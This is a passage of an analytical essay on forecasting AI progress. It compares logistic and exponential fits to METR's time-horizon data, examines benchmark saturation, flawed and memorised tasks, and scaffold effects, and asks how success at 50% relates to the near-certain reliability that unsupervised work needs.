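The base ability *b* comes mostly from the size of the model and its training data, and *r* is the extra ability from training it to reason, which is zero for models without reasoning. Each follows its own logistic curve. On this account, base ability improved exponentially until making models bigger became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and that of reasoning on 6 June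 2026. The horizon flattens unless something comparable to reasoning follows.

The comparison of the curves used mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives the typical size of an error. The errors only make sense in minutes, since the longest horizon in the data was under three hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
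|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two technologies, each logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two technologies, each a flexible spline | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two technologies, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison favours the single logistic curve, which seems to fit much better. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the error in minutes, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon when fitting its line. Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that overshoots GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 squared minutes to the total error, while one that predicts twice GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would count about 50 times as much as the other. The logistic curve could therefore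 do well despite large proportional errors in the first five years, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

The bottom row of the table is another sign that the errors reflect the fitting method. If γ₂ is zero, the model with two exponential technologies reduces to a single exponential like METR's, so it should fit at least as well. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-technology models to pass-or-fail results on individual tasks and only afterwards scored them on horizons. They acknowledge that these comparisons aren't fair and that their own model has more parameters. All the errors are also in-sample, which means they measure how well a curve fits the data used to fit it and are little help in forecasting the next AI model's performance.

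A better check is to compare the curve's predictions with results for models that were not in the fit. Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the tasks they used, METR measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve therefore stood at about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

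Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling. METR's January table, published 11 days before the preprint, put its horizon at 289 minutes on the same older tasks, but the preprint's list of models stops at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That estimate alone could not rule out the ceiling, because its interval reached down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured it on newer tasks, which had lengthened the horizons of recent models by up to 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives about 310 minutes, roughly the bottom of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half of the central estimate. By the autumn, the best models could do tasks of about 40 hours, 12 times the original ceiling.

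The two-technology model does somewhat better because it puts the slowdown later. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. But that exponential was too low. A line that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches only about six and a half hours by July, and Opus 4.6 had passed that five months earlier. A logistic curve also loses half its growth rate by its inflection point, so the contribution from reasoning should have been slowing by June. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling is shorter than the 4.3 months (131 days) it had found for the period since 2023. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't prove that growth sped up, but they don't support a slowdown.

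Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, said that data alone could not rule out either that or a plateau, and described their aim as showing how fragile the existing forecasts were. The later conference version has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which the measurements since February don't support. The paper's call for better ways of judging AI forecasts still looks sound, partly because its own curve failed so quickly.

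### Straight lines made of S-curves

The two-technology model also contains the best argument for expecting the line to continue. If each new technology follows an S-curve and multiplies what came before, a series of them can look like a steady exponential. For example, if each technology multiplies the horizon by 16 over 16 months, and the next starts just as the last levels off, the horizon doubles every four months on average. Over several years, the points lie close to a straight line on a log scale, with some waves, even though every technology has a ceiling.

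Evidence that one technology has passed its inflection point isn't enough to predict a plateau in overall capability. Ge and colleagues may well be right that the gains from bigger models had slowed by late 2024, but capability kept rising because developers introduced reasoning models.

The forecast then depends on when breakthroughs arrive and whether they continue. If a breakthrough comes eight months late in the example, the horizon stays flat for eight months and every later date slips by the same amount. If no more come after the next one, the horizon grows from 40 hours to 640 hours, almost four working months, and stops there. Ge and colleagues raise this objection to METR's trend line, which they read as predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving on schedule. They grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but see no guarantee of more.

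Their mathematical proof makes the point sharper than they may have intended. For the proof they simplify the model to a product of *k* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) · σ(*x* − 2α) · … · σ(*x* − *k*α)

Here *x* is time and α is the gap between inflections. Long before its inflection, each curve adds one unit to the growth rate, so the product initially grows at rate *k*. The rate falls by about one unit each time a curve passes its inflection. With four technologies, it goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the doubling time can only lengthen. METR's doubling times have shortened instead, from 196 days over the full record to 89 days since 2024.

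The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows progress to speed up, because the factor 1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*) is close to 1 before reasoning arrives and rises afterwards. Whether the trend plateaus or stays exponential for a long time therefore depends on whether technologies that contribute almost nothing today will start to contribute later. A curve fitted to past horizons can't show this, because a technology that hasn't started contributing has had no effect on those horizons.

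A forecaster can still estimate how often new technologies have arrived. The horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, while developers moved from building bigger models to training them to follow instructions and then to reason. A forecaster could have extended the long-run trend without knowing which method would come next. That is a decent reason to expect three or four more doublings, enough for a forecast about month-long tasks. It is a much weaker reason to expect ten, which would also require the spending and research effort behind those methods to keep growing.

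AI that speeds up its own development could also bend the curve upwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's study of Anthropic clearly supports an earlier date at which AI could fully automate AI research. He is more cautious about whether progress would then keep accelerating, since researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. In his view, a doubling of speed with no sign of that shortage rules out the strictest version of the worry, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

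### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's long-run trend line has so far been too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. At 207 days per doubling, the best model a year later would have reached about 2 hours 40 minutes, but even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was about twice that. METR published new doubling times in January 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, a 196-day doubling time projects a horizon of 14 hours by early September 2026, a 131-day doubling time 24 hours, and an 89-day doubling time 48 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, had a measured horizon of about 40 hours.

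The shortest window, which had the fewest models, therefore came closest. One success over nine months, on tasks that had changed in between, is too little evidence to conclude that forecasters should always use the latest stretch of a curve. But anyone who chose the long-run average because it seemed cautious was wrong by a factor of almost three.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction. It predicted that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last, and its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. On the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter called this strong evidence against the curve. Another pointed to SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of August. The best score was 75%, up from about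 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made only about half of the predicted gain.

The commenters were right about 2025, since Opus 4.6 was still at about 70 minutes in February 2026. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the forecast for the end of 2025 came true only a few months late. Models have since fallen behind the forecast again. Naam notes that on a METR-style scale the scenario had AI doing tasks that take people months by now, while the best models complete tasks that take people about a working week, and only half the time.

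On another measure, the speed-up of research, progress is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. thezvi puts Anthropic several months ahead of its schedule, and says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's broadest range for Anthropic's overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster can predict too fast a rise in task lengths and too slow a rise in AI's effect on research, so a single verdict on AI 2027's pace would be misleading.

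An economic forecast also needs benchmark growth to carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's data from its own research provide a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's logistic formula holds for these tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. These horizons are far below METR's, and the calculation uses only two groups of tasks and extrapolates the March figure to shorter tasks. Still, the pace is only a little slower than METR's. Naam, who looks at 80% success between June and October, finds growth far slower than extended benchmark trends predict.

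People who forecast AI progress by judgement, without extending a curve, have mostly underestimated its speed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. O'Neill and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026.

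A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would already have made it. A shift of 30 years therefore suggests that the crowd underrated the trend, though a run of real surprises could have had the same effect. It doesn't show that 2032 is right, because no such system had arrived and a crowd can overcorrect. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, computer scientists gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every cognitive and physical task by 2047. That standard is much harder to meet than a benchmark, since it includes plumbing and nursing, for which there is no seven-year chart of AI's progress.

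## What a nearly solved benchmark can and cannot show

METR's time horizon can keep rising as long as METR finds longer tasks, but it covers only software work. For mathematics, science or general knowledge, a forecaster usually has only percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100%.

### Why a percentage score bends

The invented model family gains one unit of log-odds every year. From year 3 to year 5 its score rises by 23.1 points a year, to 73.1%. A straight line through those years predicts 96% for year 6 and 119% for year 7, but the models score 88% and 95%. Early in the curve, a straight line predicts scores that are too low. At year 2 the score is 11.9%, up 7.2 points from the year before. At that pace the models would need more than five years to reach 50%, but they need only two.

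The next table gives three gains in both units.

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 89% to 92% | 3 | 0.35 |
| 89% to 99% | 10 | 2.50 |

A gain from 89% to 92% on a benchmark is nearly as large in log-odds as a gain from 50% to 60%. This is because the smaller gain cuts the failure rate by more than a quarter, compared with a fifth for the larger one.

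Extending the trend in log-odds removes the bend, but only if the forecaster knows where the ceiling is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, Lee traces scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model would struggle to pass 93%. GPT-4.1 is 0.37 log-odds better than GPT-4 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.81 better if it is 93.5%, so a forecaster who assumed 100% would have missed more than half of the improvement.

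### Faulty tasks and memorised answers

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 programming tasks and kept 500. Each task gives a model a bug report from a public software project, and the model must write a fix that passes tests it never sees. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of the tasks, about 82, to be badly flawed. In one, the tests look for a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

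Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. To reach the 85% that AI 2027 had predicted for August 2025, a model would therefore have to pass some tasks that OpenAI considers nearly impossible. Models that scored below 85% had less room to improve than their scores suggested.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in half a year. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that matched what the hidden tests required. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fixes or wording of certain tasks, so the models had evidently seen those tasks in training.

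Faulty tasks lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so models with very different abilities can get the same score. A model that scores 80.9% has passed about 404 tasks. If all of them are sound, it has solved 97% of the 418 sound tasks. If 31 of them are flawed tasks that it passed from memory, it has solved only 89%. The gap between 89% and 97% is about 1.2 in log-odds, which is more than a year of progress for the invented model family.

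OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. If those tasks only blocked correct solutions, no model could score much above 70%. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes, but reviewing engineers chose this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. In others, the model probably guessed or remembered unstated requirements. The score is therefore too high on some tasks and too low on others, and a forecaster can't correct it without reviewing each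 task.

Rebuilding a test is another way to check for memorisation. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may be because the tasks were harder, but the lower figure is the better starting point for forecasting how AI will handle newly discovered weaknesses.

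### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 98% in fourteen months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath in 2024 because hard mathematics tests for AI models were running out. Leading models at first solved under 2% of it. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Epoch thought AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). The best score at launch was about 5%, and a few days later Wolf (2025) reported 6.3% for o4-mini in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*.

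The table shows how the score rose. Epoch keeps two problems public and scores models on the rest. The number of problems solved is inferred from the published percentages.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Problems solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 9 of 48 | −1.5 |
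| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | 34 of 41 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% | 37 of 41 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | 3.7 |

The rise from 38% to 83% happened while Epoch was changing the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and in Tier 4 Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If no model could have solved those 19, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions came from about 30 sound problems, a success rate of around 60%. Up to half of the rise could then be due to the corrections.

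Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had already changed the test conditions in November 2025, when it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they kept running out. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Faulty problems are therefore much more misleading for forecasting when AI will reach a given score than for judging which model is best.

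Scoring errors can also make a model look as if it has reached its limit. Before the audit, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and together those runs solved only one problem that no run outside the 32 had solved. Some of the remaining problems were surely too hard for the model, but others may have had wrong answers in the scoring program.

The last three rows of the table show a weakness of log-odds. Claude Fable 5 solved about three more problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra solved three more than Claude Fable 5, but the first gain raised log-odds by 0.6 and the second by 1.5. If Astra had missed one more problem, its log-odds would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, and if it had solved all 41, they would have been infinite. Log-odds straighten the curve, but luck changes them far more near the top, so the last few scores on a small test can't show whether progress is speeding up.

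Memorisation is a less convincing explanation here than it was for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. Training on the 28 should have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference isn't statistically significant. In September 2026 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier AI solutions had relied on numerical shortcuts but this one was close to his own.

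Astra's score is good evidence that it can solve most research-level problems of this kind, which have a definite answer that a program can check. It doesn't show how well the model would do on harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that no mathematician had settled. The models had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra settled two of them, or 3%, and the other models settled none. Astra therefore scores near the maximum on one mathematics test and near zero on another, and neither score shows how fast it is improving.

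### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of scaffold

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, went through most of its range even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored the best model at 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for Astra in early September. A straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted about 40% for that date, and a straight line through their log-odds would have predicted 60% to 65%. One correct forecast from two points could be luck, but the first line's forecast was too low, as expected in the steep part of an S-curve.

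The foundation reported 99.9% for the same model on the day it reported 62.7%. The higher score came from a scaffold with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the higher score to claim that the model saturates the test, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. A forecaster who put 99.9% on the same line as the July score would mistake a 37-point gain from better scaffolding for six weeks of progress in the model. But the higher score matters too, because a company that uses the model can also give it a better scaffold.

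### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, and found that nearly half could no longer reliably separate the best models. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*]

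Here *n* is the number of questions. The index is 1 when the five models have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. If a test has 400 questions and the top five models score between 86% and 90%, the uncertainty is about 10 points, *R* is 0.39 and the index is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level and 14 reached 0.9.

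The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. In the example, dividing by *n* would cut the uncertainty to about 2 points and the index from 0.86 to 0.05. When they made this change on the real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

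The index also can't distinguish a nearly solved test from one on which every model is stuck at a low score. If the top five models on the 400-question test score between 26% and 30%, the index is 0.92, higher than for the models near 90%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that they often can't separate it from saturation with their data. Unlike models near 90%, those stuck at 30% clearly haven't mastered the tasks, and a new training method could raise their scores.

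Benchmark age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. That difference alone isn't statistically significant, but age still mattered when the researchers analysed all the features together. This is a problem for forecasters, because the benchmarks with the longest records are also the most likely to have flattened. Larger tests had lower scores on the index, partly because of the formula, since more questions mean less uncertainty. With 10,000 questions instead of 400, the example's index would be 0.47.

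Private test questions, open-ended answers and varied question templates made no reliable difference to saturation. The result for private questions is weak because only 8 of the 60 benchmarks had them, but FrontierMath is consistent with it. Most of its problems are private, and Tier 4 still lasted only fourteen months. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on its first version in July 2026. Expert questions seem to delay saturation without preventing it.

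### Many benchmarks on one scale

Instead of following one benchmark until it saturates, a forecaster can combine many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. The capability scale has no upper limit, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

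The method works because some models have scores on both old and new tests. Suppose α is 1 for two tests and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 95% on the same test, so its capability is 2.9. B also scores 10% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 5.1. If model C scores 50% on the harder test, its capability is also 5.1, and a forecaster can compare C with A even though A and C have no test in common.

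Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their approach resembles the item-response theory that Fithian and Nguyen applied to METR's tasks, but it uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual questions. This lets them include many more benchmarks, but it introduces some arbitrary weights. For example, splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence.

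On the combined scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, even though the fit used no dates. But a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. The combined scale removes the flattening that occurs as scores near a test's maximum, but a new training method can still change the slope.

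Epoch maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. The index rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 17 points in the next 13 months. The combined measure therefore showed no sign of a plateau while Tier 4 scores were approaching the maximum.

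The index also agrees quite well with METR's measurements. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the horizon by about 48. The step from GPT-5 to Astra is 0.7 times as large on Epoch's index, which implies a multiple of about 15. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's older tasks and 214 minutes on the newer ones, so the predicted horizon for Astra is between 35 and 54 hours. METR's update put it at about 40 hours. This check is rough because the index and the formula come from different sets of data, but it does test the formula on a model that didn't exist when Ho and colleagues fitted it.

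Even when tests are combined, the difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while almost every model scores near zero on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty. A forecaster could conclude that such a test is years out of reach just before models begin to solve it. Sudden changes are also hard to confirm. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their detector still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it showed growth speeding up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024. That would be weak evidence on its own, but METR's horizons show a similar change.

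A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In the tables that noze describes, Astra, which nearly saturates Tier 4, was last on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Two models with the same index could therefore be worth very different amounts to a software company or a mapping agency.

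The index's units have no economic meaning either. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and they suggest converting scores into time horizons. Extending their trend to October 2028 gives a score of 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even that wide interval depends on the link between scores and horizons holding far beyond the data. The benchmarks behind the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Ho and colleagues warn that they fall well short of covering economically useful work. A forecaster can use the index to predict that next year's best model should beat this year's by about as much as GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5, but not to predict how many more insurance claims it will settle.

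## From succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always

Ho and colleagues' trend gives a 50% horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, meaning the length of task that AI is predicted to complete half the time. But forecasting when AI will do paid work unsupervised requires the length of task it completes nearly every time. METR's formula can also give that figure, which is far shorter.

### The formula at 80%, 95% and 99%

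For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula *t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β) gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. At *p* = 0.99, the bracket equals 1/99, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives about 1/2,100, which is then multiplied by 12 hours. The same formula gives 71 minutes at 80% and 5 minutes at 95%.

The low slope causes most of this drop. Cutting the odds of failure to a tenth divides the task length by 46 at a slope of 0.6, compared with 10 at a slope of 1. If the horizon doubles every four months and the slope stays the same, 99% success on 12-hour tasks comes 11 doublings after 50% success. A forecaster who dates the 50% mark to February 2026 would then date the 99% mark to about October 2029.

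METR's formula is least trustworthy at these extremes, because different curves that pass near the same 50% point give very different answers. The next table compares three of these curves. The second column uses METR's ordinary fit. The third uses one slope for all models, the version that predicted new results best. METR's figures imply that this slope is about 0.84. The last column assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work.

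| Success rate | Own slope (0.6) | Shared slope (0.84) | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 8 h 20 min | 12 h |
| 80% | 71 min | 96 min | 3 h 52 min |
| 95% | 5 min | 15 min | 53 min |
| 99% | 20 s | 2 min | 10 min |

At 50% the longest estimate is less than one and a half times the shortest. At 99% it is 30 times the shortest.

The constant-risk column comes from a proposal in Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which compared an AI agent to a radioactive atom. In his model, the 50% horizon is a half-life, the 80% horizon is about a third as long, and each further nine of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) divides the length by ten. He dropped the idea in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents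 Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord adds that the Weibull curve fits METR's data almost as well as METR's own logistic curve, but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He thinks the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

Running the same tasks more times wouldn't be enough to measure a model's 99% horizon. METR estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and its whole suite has 228. That estimate makes sense, because a model that fails 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if faulty tasks capped every score at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

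METR fits one two-parameter curve to all the tasks, so even the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. A model that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, although it hasn't become worse at any task.

### The objection to the 50% bar

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and many people online took this as a sign that AI had outgrown the test. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had outgrown it only at an arbitrary 50% success level, and that the test would have plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He argued that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI, and that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it.

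He was right that the test had room left. Naam put the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, while the suite's longest tasks take 30 hours. But one reader commented on the post that a 50% success rate is already very useful when a person checks the work before anyone relies on it, since the user can keep the successes and discard the rest. The same reader thought that work going straight to customers needs 95% to 99.9%.

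Suppose a task takes an employee 12 hours, the AI's attempt costs almost nothing, and checking it takes one hour. If the AI succeeds half the time, the employee spends, on average, one hour checking and six hours redoing failed attempts, for a total of seven hours instead of 12. If checking takes six hours, the AI saves no time.

Errors that the employee misses matter even more. Suppose the employee misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later takes 100 hours to fix. The average time per task at 50% success rises from 7 hours to 11.4, which wipes out almost all of the time saved. At 95% success, the average is about 2 hours, even with the missed errors. So a model with 50% success can already save a great deal of work on code with good tests, but may save none on a legal opinion whose mistakes are discovered a year later. METR's researchers similarly think that some tasks, where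 mistakes are serious and hard to spot, need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

Marcus also objected that nobody knows whether the curves at 95% or 99% will keep rising. METR expects them to, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the doubling times were 207 and 204 days. This is weak evidence, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In that paper, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon is ten times shorter, which suggests that reliability is falling behind. If every model's curve is fitted with the same slope, the ratio is about five and the apparent lag disappears. The data aren't enough to tell which way of fitting is correct.

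Another reply to Marcus is that people aren't perfectly reliable either. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, and some of its own contractors failed at long tasks. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, therefore measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those contractors. On that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and AI would match people on tasks of every length in about 2026 or 2027.

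The comparison is fair in principle, but the result is extremely unstable. A follow-up post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. Claude Opus 4.5's figure would be 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. When the human and AI success curves have similar slopes, a small shift in either one moves their crossing point by an enormous distance. In the author's estimates, the date for matching people moved much less, from early to late 2026, but both dates assume that METR's contractors, who had little background on each task, are the right people to match.

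### Retrying and splitting the work

A user who can recognise a good answer can cheaply raise the success rate by running the model several times. If the runs were independent, seven attempts at 50% each would include at least one success 99% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always solved another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, three attempts raise its overall success from 50% to 63%, seven raise it to 66%, and no number of attempts raises it past 67%.

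The same consistency makes a model more dependable on tasks it has already done. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded on all four of four attempts. This shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average. If every run were an independent draw with odds that depended only on the task's length, the factor would be 5 with a slope of 1, and 16 with a slope of 0.6. A firm that uses AI for the same few jobs every day can find out which ones it always gets right, and hand them over long before the average success rate nears 99%. This works only if tomorrow's jobs closely resemble today's, and METR's repeated runs don't test how close the resemblance must be, because they used identical tasks.

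Another option is to cut a long task into short ones. On METR's curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 succeeds at 82% of one-hour tasks. If a 12-hour task were twelve of these in a row, with no chance to correct mistakes, the model would complete it only 9% of the time. Its success rate on 12-hour tasks is 50%. Either the risk of failure falls as the model gets further into a task, as Ord concluded, or tasks differ in ways their length doesn't capture.

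Zhao shows why the same curve could fit any of these explanations. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure in each hour and the other half a 50% risk. In the first hour, 25% of runs fail. Most of the failures are in the risky half, so the surviving runs come increasingly from the safe half. Of the runs that survive the first hour, 17% fail in the second, and 11% of the remainder fail in the third. The average risk falls each hour, although no task becomes safer. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could arise in this way. Such a curve could also arise from tasks whose risk rises as the work goes on.

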